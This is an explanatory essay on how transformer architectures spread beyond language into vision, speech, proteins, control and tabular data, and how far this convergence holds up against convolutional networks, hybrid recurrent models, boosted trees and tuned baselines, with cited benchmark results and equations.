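Here p is the probability that the student gives to an answer. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%. A convolutional teacher with only 80.0% accuracy produced a better student, with 82.7%. The group thought the student was probably picking up the inductive bias of convolution from its teacher. If so, the student has a soft bias in Wilson's sense.

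A DeiT trained on labels alone disagreed with the convolutional network on 13.3% of photographs, while a DeiT trained with that network as its teacher disagreed on 10.2%. This is weaker evidence, because any student model's predictions become more like its teacher's during training. The best DeiT scored 85.2%, compared with 84.15% for the same architecture pretrained on JFT.

### Was it the architecture?

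DeiT called the original comparison into question, because if a new training recipe could raise a transformer's score by five points, it might do the same for an old convolutional network.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, changed only the training procedure for ResNet-50, a 2015 design that papers still used as the standard baseline for new architectures. Accuracy rose from 75.3% in the original work to 80.4%, after 4.6 days of training on four graphics processors.

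They also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small transformer with about as many parameters. They spent considerable effort on finding the best recipe for each network, with the same number of passes through the data, and then trained both networks with both recipes:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

The choice of recipe therefore determines which network scores higher, even when both use the same one. Perhaps the fairest comparison uses each network's own recipe, which puts the transformer half a point ahead. That lead is small but more than luck, since 100 repeated runs of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On a separate set of new photographs, the transformer was ahead with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with the first.

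A few months later, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of the remaining difference came from attention and how much from other features of the design. Their opponent was Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the picture and shifts the windows from layer to layer. It also reduces the resolution in stages. Both ideas resemble convolutional networks, and they had made Swin practical for tasks such as finding objects in large photographs. Liu and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and made it more like Swin, one step at a time, without ever adding attention:

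| Step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its usual training | 76.1 |
| Training recipe of the transformers | 78.8 |
| Proportions of the stages and first layer as in Swin | 79.5 |
| Separate filters for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5 |
| Layers that widen and then narrow, and 7-by-7 filters | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of the transformer's type | 81.5 |
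| Separate layers for reducing the resolution | 82.0 |
| Swin of the same size, for comparison | 81.3 |

Of the 5.9 points gained, 2.7 came from changes in training alone. The rest came from design details that transformers happened to have, most of which vision researchers had already tried separately in convolutional networks. The finished design, ConvNeXt, also kept up with Swin at larger sizes. After pretraining on 14 million photographs, a large ConvNeXt scored 87.5% and a large Swin 87.3%, and at finding objects ConvNeXt led by 54.8 to 53.9 in average precision. Liu and colleagues also built a version with ViT's layout, which keeps the same resolution throughout, and at three sizes its accuracy was within 0.2 points of ViT's.

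Supporters of the transformer could still object that 14 million photographs is not many, and that transformers show their strengths at larger scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this objection in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) by pretraining NFNets, a convolutional family published at about the same time as ViT, on roughly 4 billion labelled photographs. They left the architecture unchanged, so its success can't have come from lessons from later transformers.

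| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, in thousands of core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Largest NFNet | 90.3 | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2 | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3 | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 280 |

One more fine-tuning technique raised the NFNet to 90.4%. The comparison is a little rough, because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from earlier papers, estimated their training time on newer chips, and used a slightly larger collection of photographs. They had also optimised the NFNets for those chips. But a large advantage for transformers would have shown up despite these differences, and none did. The factor of two to four that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured seems to have come largely from comparing transformers with a lightly modified design from 2015.

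*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a comparison by Conwell and colleagues in which convolutional networks and ViTs with matched training also predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training objective and the choice of pictures mattered more than the architecture. The old rule that convolutional networks win with little data and ViTs with plenty still appears in literature reviews such as *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025). The part about little data has held up better. When Touvron and colleagues trained from scratch on just 50,000 small pictures, a convolutional network still beat DeiT, by 98.0% to 97.5%.

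The same kind of test had given a different result in language, where LSTMs fell behind transformers on the same text and the gap seemed to widen with scale. The second wave therefore had a technical cause in language that it mostly lacked in vision, at least for classifying photographs.

### Why vision adopted it anyway

Isaac Robinson of Roboflow, a computer vision software company, argued the transformer's side in a conference talk, *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (Robinson, 2026). He accepts that ConvNeXt beat both ViT and Swin in the standard ImageNet test. He attributes transformers' eventual success in vision to pretraining methods that suit them especially well and to speed improvements that other people made for language models.

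The clearest example of such pretraining is the masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2021. It hides three quarters of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest, as BERT does with missing words. A transformer can leave out the hidden patches and process a shorter sequence, which saves computation, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. A large ViT pretrained this way reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet without using any other photographs, so pretraining had largely made up for the missing assumptions. A similar method in the first ViT paper had improved accuracy by only two points.

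Meta tested the idea with Hiera, another of Robinson's examples. Its designers started with a transformer that had many built-in assumptions about images, removed them one by one, and used masked pretraining to teach the network what those assumptions had provided. The resulting network was faster. ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, also used masked pretraining in 2023, so Robinson goes too far in claiming that such networks can't use it at all. However, ConvNeXt V2 needed a special kind of convolution to skip the hidden regions, whereas a ViT needs no changes.

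Working with text was another attraction. In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their captions. One network turns picture i into a vector uᵢ, a second turns caption j into a vector vⱼ, and training raises the probability of the right pairing:

p(caption j | picture i) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · vₖ / τ)

The number τ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. A user can classify photographs by writing captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the one that best matches each photograph. The formula works with any image network. OpenAI trained CLIP with both ResNets and ViTs and found the ViTs about three times as efficient. Smith and colleagues saw no advantage for transformers in classification, but they acknowledged that using similar components for several kinds of data could be a practical advantage. They cite Fuyu, a 2023 model that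 feeds image patches directly into a language transformer, without a separate image network.

Robinson's last argument is about software. FlashAttention, written with language models in mind, computes attention in small blocks to avoid moving the whole table of comparisons in and out of slow memory. According to Robinson, Hiera's speed advantage over ViT was measured without FlashAttention, and with it the difference hardly matters. Chips helped too. Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *LeViT* that attention competes well on highly parallel hardware, although they borrowed the shrinking resolution of convolutional networks to make their own transformer faster. This looks like a case of the hardware lottery, in which a method wins because it suits the available machines. Attention had no speed lead in 2022, when a mid-sized ConvNeXt processed 96 images a second and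 the matching Swin processed 85 on the same graphics processor.

### What vision systems used in 2025 and 2026

For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 billion Instagram images, without captions or labels. Other programs can use its features without changing its weights. With a detector trained on top of the fixed network, it reached an average precision of 66.1 on COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark, and beat systems that had been fine-tuned in full for the task. Razavian and colleagues had taken much the same approach in 2014, when they trained a support vector machine on features from a convolutional network.

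A network of that size needs too much compute for most uses, so Siméoni and colleagues used it as a teacher to train several smaller ones, some of them ViTs and others ConvNeXts. Training the ConvNeXts this way reversed the arrangement in DeiT, where a convolutional network had taught a transformer. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, tests two of the ViTs, with 86 and 307 million parameters, and two of the ConvNeXts, with 89 and 198 million.

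Among large pretrained image networks, though, ViTs are now the usual choice. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) proposes a form of attention that needs less computation and compares it with widely used networks, including three from the CLIP family and two versions of DINOv2, all of which are ViTs. Meta's Segment Anything models outline the objects in a picture. According to Robinson, the first used a ViT with masked pretraining, SAM 2 replaced the plain ViT with Hiera, and SAM 3 went back to a ViT with a great deal of pretraining.

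SAM 3 is harder to run on small devices. It has about 800 million parameters and takes 300 milliseconds per picture on a modest graphics processor, which is too slow for many cameras and robots. Roboflow, a vendor, reports that its smaller models run about 40 times faster than a fine-tuned SAM 3 at the same accuracy, on a benchmark that Roboflow designed. These models are also derived from a pretrained transformer.

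### Speech, image generation, proteins and control

In speech, transformers led the public rankings by early 2022, as Fishman and Hancox-Li noted. OpenAI's Whisper, released later that year, has an architecture close to that of the 2017 translation model. It takes in a spectrogram, passes it through two convolutional layers and a transformer, and outputs text. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the internet. On clearly read audiobooks, it did no better than a good earlier system trained on that kind of recording, but it made about 55% fewer errors on other collections. Deep Speech 2, seven years earlier, had been weak on noisy and unfamiliar recordings.

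Generating pictures is harder than classifying them, because the network has to supply every detail. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues combined two transformers and trained them on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Quanta Magazine reported that the generated faces, at moderate resolution, were at least as convincing by a standard score as those from convolutional networks. The leading image generators of 2022 instead removed noise step by step, still using a convolutional network. At the end of that year, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the convolutional network with a transformer that reads patches. On ImageNet pictures, their model scored 2.27 on the usual measure of distance from real photographs, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier system of this type.

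The most famous result outside language came from biology. In a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein with an error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's error was 2.8 ångströms.

Attention is at the centre of AlphaFold 2, but a great deal of biology and geometry surrounds it. The program first searches databases for related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in space. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and updates this table through triangles. If i is near j and j is near k, then i can't be far from k:

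d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

A final component treats each amino acid as a rigid piece in three dimensions and produces the same shape regardless of the protein's orientation. A biologist could recognise all of these parts. Quanta's description of AlphaFold as a program "with transformer components" is therefore more accurate than Fishman and Hancox-Li's description of it as a transformer. AlphaFold belongs to the second wave because it relies on attention, but its makers needed almost as much knowledge of proteins as the designers of SIFT needed of images.

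In control, the Atari system of 2015 needed a separately trained network for each game, while DeepMind's Gato of 2022 is a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that uses the same weights for every task. Gato turns words, image patches, button presses and robot arm movements into tokens in a single sequence, and predicts the next action as a language model predicts the next word. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. That is a low threshold, and Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialised programs, which had to be built first.

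Convolutional networks remain common in robot vision. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) compares a small DINOv3 transformer with ResNet-18, a convolutional network from 2015, for interpreting a robot's camera images. It also mentions OpenVLA, a robot control model that gets its image features from pretrained networks such as DINOv2.

### How researchers described the change

Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at Tesla, gave the best-known description of this convergence in a Twitter thread in December 2021. He wrote that about ten years earlier, nobody could read papers across vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning because the approaches had so little in common. The papers began to resemble each other during the 2010s. In the two years before the thread, the architectures also became nearly identical as these fields adopted the transformer, which he noted can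 be defined in about 200 lines of code.

In his view, fields still differed mainly in their data and in how they turned a problem into a sequence of vectors and back, and sometimes in how the network encoded position and which elements could attend to which. Although he worked in vision, papers from every area had become relevant to him, and an improvement in one could spread to the others almost by copying and pasting. He also expected the common architecture to concentrate software and hardware work, and so to speed up progress everywhere. FlashAttention, which appeared the following year, is a good example of this. AlphaFold 2 fits his description less well, because most of its design went into turning a protein into vectors and back.

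Fishman and Hancox-Li note that other researchers mostly made such remarks in interviews, blog posts and press releases, because the development was so new. These accounts of individual experience are believable, but nobody had measured how many researchers shared the experience or how well the readers understood what they read.

The rankings of the time also made the change look more complete than it was. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that transformers held the top five places on ImageNet in early 2022. Quanta, which counted differently, ranked a combination of convolution and attention first and an updated ViT second, with purely convolutional networks barely in the top ten. A likely candidate for Quanta's first place is the hybrid in *CoAtNet* (2021), which scored 90.88%. Neil Houlsby, one of ViT's designers, thought it "quite likely" that vision transformers or their descendants would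 replace convolutional networks in the medium term. Wang, who hoped for a universal architecture, pointed out that many of the new models still used the best parts of convolution, and expected future models to use both convolution and attention.

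## 2023 to 2026: how far the convergence reaches

Wang predicted that future vision models would combine attention with older components. This has since happened in language, where the transformer had seemed least likely to be displaced. Several open-weight language models of 2025 and 2026, whose trained weights anyone can download, replace most of their attention layers with a new kind of recurrent layer. Meanwhile, transformers have advanced in tabular data, which both waves had largely left to decision trees, and one now leads the main benchmarks.

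### Using part of the network at a time

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the small network after a transformer's attention layer with many of them, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. A learned router scores the experts for token x, picks the set T with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ_{i ∈ T} gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, without anyone assigning the experts subjects. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. Using fewer parameters per token reduces computation but not memory use, since the whole network still has to fit in memory.

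Sparse attention saves compute in a similar way, by limiting the comparisons between tokens. The newsletter article *The Post-Transformer Era* explains that DeepSeek 3.2 learns which earlier tokens to ignore. A scoring step that takes little compute ranks the earlier tokens, and full attention then runs on the top 2,048. At token 100,000, full attention therefore makes about a fiftieth of the usual comparisons. The scoring step still covers every earlier token, so some quadratic growth remains, but in a calculation that takes much less compute.

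### Memory of a fixed size

A language model that is writing text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so that it needn't compute them again. This store is called the cache, and it grows with every token. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, puts it at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens, more than most hardware can hold. A common layout for a model of that size has 80 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number. That gives

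80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

or about 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. Dubach also cites a proof that exact attention can't avoid quadratic growth in computation unless a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is false. A faster model therefore has to compute something a little different. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) survey the candidates, which include cheaper forms of attention, recurrent networks, state-space models and hybrids of these with attention.

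Linear attention is the easiest to derive. In ordinary attention, the weight of word s for the current word t depends on exp(qₜ · kₛ). The exponential ties the query to the key, so the model has to keep every key until the query arrives. Without the exponential and the division that follows it, the sum has a simpler form:

oₜ = Σₛ (qₜ · kₛ) vₛ = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

S is a table of numbers that the model updates at every word. It can then discard that word's key and value. If keys and values have 128 entries each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. The cache of an ordinary attention head reaches that size after 64 words.

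The disadvantage is that facts with similar keys run together. Suppose the memory holds the value 5 under some key of length 1, and later text changes the value to 3. The sum above would return 8. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of linear attention, first reads out what the memory already holds under the key and then corrects the difference:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With α and β both equal to 1, the memory now returns 3. A smaller α makes all older content fade, and β sets how much of the correction to apply. The network computes α and β from the current word.

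State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, came from signal processing but have much the same form:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The tables A and B depend on the current input. This resembles the recurrent networks of 2016, but no nonlinear function surrounds the update, which allows much faster training. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one linear step, so a processor can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so train on a whole text in parallel. LSTM steps don't combine this way, which is why Danieli and colleagues needed Newton's method to speed them up.

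A recurrent model's memory has a fixed size, so it can't hold a long text word for word. Ai2, a research institute that publishes the Olmo language models, compared a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid early in training. On tokens that repeated earlier text, the recurrent model fell behind the other two because it had no attention layer to look up the original. The hybrid did particularly well on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. Ai2 suggests that recurrent layers may be better at keeping track of a changing situation. It also warns that the average error over all tokens hides such differences. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* found a redesigned LSTM ahead of transformers on average error, so that result doesn't rule out a weakness in copying.

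Most developers have therefore kept some attention layers. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the new recurrent layers all work best when combined with attention. Among the open-weight hybrids of 2025 and 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative, while IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba layers. Ai2 has also released a hybrid, Olmo Hybrid. Jamba, an early hybrid from 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, while Qwen3-Next has one for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. At Qwen3-Next's ratio, only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache, which would shrink the 320 gigabytes in Dubach's example to about 80.

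These companies have moved away from the 2017 architecture in nearly the same direction, so their models still resemble each other. But their engineers again have to decide which layers to use and in what order, as network designers did in 2016.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

Two computer scientists, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a bet on how long the transformer will last. The repository for the bet's web page, Rush's *transformers-bet* (2022), dates from March of that year. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027.

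The bet was still open in early December 2026, and forecasters favoured Frankle by very different margins. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* gave him a 64% chance. On a nearly identical question from the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters had put the chance at 98% by November 2025. One Manifold trader gave up a position on Rush's side, expecting researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

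Uncertainty about what counts as "Transformer-like" may explain part of the gap. A trader who had asked Rush reported that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba and got no clear ruling.

Other markets have needed their own definitions, and these conflict. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention layers. Linear attention counts, but state-space layers do not. Qwen3-Next would qualify if Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. Jamba, which has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, would probably not, although Gated DeltaNet and Mamba have very similar equations. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts any significant fusion of a transformer with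 other components as a new architecture, except for mixtures of experts. Under that rule, neither Qwen3-Next nor Jamba is a transformer.

The loose wording of the bet helps Frankle, because all the hybrids above keep some attention layers. On a strict reading, the result would depend on which layers the leading commercial models use, and their makers publish little about this.

### Why trees held on to tables

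An animal shelter's records form a typical table. Each row is an animal, and the columns give its age, weight, breed, arrival date and days until adoption. Predicting the last column for a new animal is the same kind of task as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, list the properties that make tables hard for neural networks. Tables mix numerical and categorical columns, the order of the columns has no meaning, and values are often missing. Convolutional filters rely on neighbouring values being related, as they are in images and text, but adjacent columns in a table need not be. Jiang and colleagues add that good results often still depend on features designed by someone who knows the subject. *A Survey on Foundation Models for Structured Data* (2026) notes that pretraining is also difficult because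 tables lack a natural unit like the word or the image patch. A 7 might be an age in one column and a kennel number in the next.

The usual method for tables is gradient boosting, in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the animal is older than eight, and ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η h_m(x)

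Tree h_m learns to predict the errors of the trees before it, and η keeps each correction small. Suppose the current prediction for an old dog is 20 days and the true wait was 50. The next tree trains on the 30-day error. If it predicts that error exactly and η = 0.1, the prediction rises by 3 days to 23.

In 2022 tree-based models were still ahead of deep learning on tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared the two on medium-sized tables, with about 10,000 rows, after an extensive search for good settings. Trees won even when their faster training was not counted. The researchers then altered the data to find out which inductive biases were responsible. Adding useless columns harmed simple networks more than it harmed trees. Smoothing out sudden jumps in the target made the trees less accurate but hardly affected the networks,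 which suggests that the networks had already been missing the jumps. Rotating the data, so that each new column was a blend of the old ones, removed the trees' lead. A tree splits on one column at a time, which is a good bias when columns such as age and weight each mean something on their own.

### A transformer trained on invented tables

TabPFN, the most successful challenger to boosted trees, is a transformer. Researchers in Freiburg developed it, and the company Prior Labs has continued the work. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN is pretrained only on synthetic tables.

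To make one, a program draws a random structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is some function of others plus noise. It samples rows from this model, picks a column as the target, and hides the target in some of the rows. The transformer has to predict the hidden values from the complete rows. Training then repeats this with a new causal model, and the first TabPFN saw millions of such tables. If D stands for the complete rows, training minimises the average of

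−log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true value y for a row x. The best possible q is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_m p(y | x, m) p(m | D)

This is an average over all the causal models m that could have produced the table, with the most weight on those that fit D best. The network never computes the sum explicitly. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the pretraining as a way to approximate Bayesian inference.

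TabPFN uses the labelled rows of a real table as GPT-3 uses the worked examples in a prompt. It processes the labelled rows together with the new ones and makes predictions without changing any weights. In the study of energetic materials, such as explosives, this took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

The first version treated each row as a token. The second treated each cell as one, and alternated between attention along rows and attention along columns, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row, which lets it take far larger tables. Prior Labs gives these limits:

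| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

A model can't always handle its maximum number of rows and its maximum number of columns in the same table. The credit risk review reports that TabPFN-3 is limited to only 200 columns when a table has a million rows.

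The transformer builds in few assumptions about tables, so its developers supply them elsewhere. For version 3.5, they adjusted the synthetic tables to include more columns with many categories, more wide tables and more grouped data. They also designed an encoding that gives each value's rank within its column, which stays the same whether the column holds incomes or their logarithms. Decision trees have this property automatically, because "income above 50,000" and "log income above 10.8" select the same rows. The hand-designed encoding therefore gives the transformer part of the trees' inductive bias.

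### Where each side wins

According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 of TabPFN was the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. However, those benchmarks included unsuitable datasets. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from 13 earlier benchmarks. Many of the rest were duplicates, didn't represent a real prediction task, or were derived from images or other non-tabular data. Of the 47 datasets in the 2022 comparison, 12 met the *TabArena* criteria.

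The group then ran 16 models, most with about 200 settings each, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. Boosted trees were still strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them after tuning and averaging over several settings. On small tables, foundation models performed best even without tuning. TabPFN v2 could not handle more than 10,000 training rows, so its results covered only part of the collection. Combining different kinds of models gave the best predictions overall.

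TabArena assumes that new rows resemble the training rows. This suits a bank that wants to find fraud among last year's transactions and can test its model on a random sample of them. If the bank wants to catch future fraud, it has to test on transactions later than the training data, which makes the task temporal. A task is grouped if the model must work for a hospital or a country that contributed no training rows.

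*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, which covers all these cases with 142 datasets selected from 1,128. It compared three tabular foundation models with eight other methods on tables of 100 to a million training rows. The foundation models won by a significant margin on half of the datasets, matched the best of the other methods on another 20%, and clearly lost on 42 datasets.

In a regression over all the datasets, only grouped tasks and training sets of more than 100,000 rows were significantly associated with the losses. Temporal tasks, wide tables and columns with many categories, which had also seemed to cause losses, were not significant. The apparent weakness on temporal tasks was mostly due to dataset size, since 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others.

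The rivals could probably have done better, because the researchers tried only 25 random settings for each. The foundation models might also have improved with fine-tuning, which nobody did. Two of them could not run on the largest tables, so the researchers gave them the score of an untuned random forest there. But TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which could run on those tables, also fell far behind in a separate test on them. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped to create other models in the comparison. Their finding that TabPFN loses on large tables is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

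Three months later, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place overall on both benchmarks. On TabArena, it led TabFM, a competing foundation model, by 84 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The expected share of wins for a lead of Δ points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so 84 points mean winning about 62% of the time. Every entry in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

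| Type of task | *Beyond IID* | Prior Labs, with TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, up to 100,000 rows | Foundation models lead | TabPFN-3.5 leads |
| Temporal, up to 100,000 rows | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Grouped, up to 100,000 rows | Tuned trees and networks lead | Roughly level |
| More than 100,000 rows | Tuned trees and networks lead | Tuned networks lead |

Prior Labs ran this evaluation itself, and on some grouped datasets it told TabPFN which group each row belonged to. The original benchmark did not provide that information. The networks that still win on large tables are plain fully connected ones from the first wave, without attention or convolution. They are the transformer's strongest rivals on that part of the benchmark, where boosted trees no longer lead.

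TabPFN does less well on hospital records than in the overall rankings, so a hospital would still have to try both it and XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN-3 on eight clinical tables. XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759, and both gaps were well beyond the variation between runs. TabPFN-3 was ahead on tables about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but those leads were within the variation.

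### Genomes, satellite images and forecasts

TabPFN shows that pretraining can work for tables. Researchers in several other fields also adopted pretraining from language and vision. They pretrained large models on genomes or satellite images, often without carefully comparing them with a small model trained for the task.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues made that comparison on more than fifty tasks in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024), published at ICLR in 2025. For genomics and satellite images, their program started from standard convolutional networks. It chose each layer's filter width and the spacing between the points a filter reads, tuned the training settings, and trained the network on the task's own data. The scores are averages over all tasks in a field.

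| Field | Tasks | Best foundation model | Tuned model, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (higher is better) | 18 | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images (higher is better) | 9 | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Time series (error, lower is better) | 28 | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The genomics result is a little less decisive than it looks. Most of the tuned network's lead came from tasks on histone modification, chemical changes to the proteins DNA winds around. By average rank, it was only just ahead of the best foundation model, at 3.69 to 3.81. The highest-scoring foundation model, Caduceus, isn't a transformer. It uses Mamba layers and, with 1.9 million parameters, outscored a transformer with 2.5 billion, which averaged 0.697.

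For satellite images, the tuned network scored within one point of the best foundation model, though it had only about a tenth as many parameters. Larger foundation models consistently did better than smaller ones of the same family, so the pretraining had some effect.

In forecasting, the tuned model was linear autoregression, a method about a century old:

xₜ = c + a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + a_p xₜ₋ₚ

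Linear autoregression forecasts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last p values. Most automatic forecasting software considers at most about five past values, and a related method with that limit had an error of 0.896. Xu and colleagues allowed p to go up to 512 and fitted the model on a graphics processor. Their version had 513 parameters and an error of 0.551. Researchers had been comparing their foundation models with a poorly configured version of autoregression. One foundation model, TTM, still did slightly better than the version Xu and colleagues fitted.

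Defenders of pretraining often argue that it helps most when labelled data are scarce. When Xu and colleagues tested this with only a fifth of the data, one foundation model beat the tuned models in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. They acknowledge that scientists also use genomic models for exploration, which the tests of classification and forecasting did not cover.

As of 2024, these results are evidence against pretraining in three fields. They are weaker evidence against shared methods, because the networks that did well on DNA and satellite images were ordinary convolutional networks, adapted by a program without help from a geneticist.

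### Structure described in words

Another kind of sharing is to turn every problem into text and give it to a language model. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to see whether language can supply the inductive biases that specialists once built into their networks. The papers cover nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and protein structures.

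Rezaee separates four abilities that a good benchmark score may not distinguish. For example, a graph of who knows whom can be written as a list of pairs, and reordering the list does not change the graph.

- A model can describe this structure if it can state that the order doesn't matter.
- The text preserves the structure if it contains all the information that the task needs.
- The model computes with the structure if its answer respects it, and so stays the same when the list is in a different order.
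- The model can learn the structure if it acquires this behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computation.

A direct test of the third ability would measure the largest change in the output f over all reorderings π:

max_π | f(x) − f(π(x)) |

Only two of the reviewed studies reported anything close to this. Nearly all the others measured accuracy, which can't show how a model reached its answer.

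The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Tan and colleagues took three well-known forecasting systems built on language models and removed or replaced the language model. Over 13 datasets, the reduced versions did better in most comparisons, with up to a thousand times less training and running time. Starting from random weights worked as well as starting from weights pretrained on text. Shuffling the input barely changed the forecasts, even though forecasting depends on the order of events. Fatemi and colleagues changed only the wording used to describe a graph, keeping the graph, task and model the same. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

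Language models did better in some settings. They can beat boosted trees when a table has only a handful of labelled rows, though trees overtake them as the data grow. SimKGC, which fills gaps in databases of facts, outperformed specialised methods, but it used text descriptions of the entries that those methods did not receive. The best case for replacing specialised models is MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, which beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks. Smaller models of the same type had trouble with rings and branches until researchers gave them information about the molecular graph.

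Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". In a typical example, protein researchers built SaProt by adding tokens for the protein's three-dimensional shape to a model that had taken only sequences as input. Researchers working on tabular data added attention that follows the links between entries, and chemists connected language models to graph software. Language models also increasingly choose and run specialised tools. One such system, MLE-STAR, won medals in 64% of the data science competitions in its evaluation, while the programs it selected did the numerical work. Rezaee calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacing the tools.

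The review has considerable limits. Rezaee selected the papers alone, and a check against a second rater gave a κ of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so another reviewer might have chosen a somewhat different set. The ratings for each kind of data are judgements rather than statistically pooled results. Direct tests of structure exist only for time series, graphs and images, and Tan and colleagues tested just three systems. For tables, chemistry and code, the review can show only that nobody has demonstrated replacement, which is weaker than showing that replacement fails.

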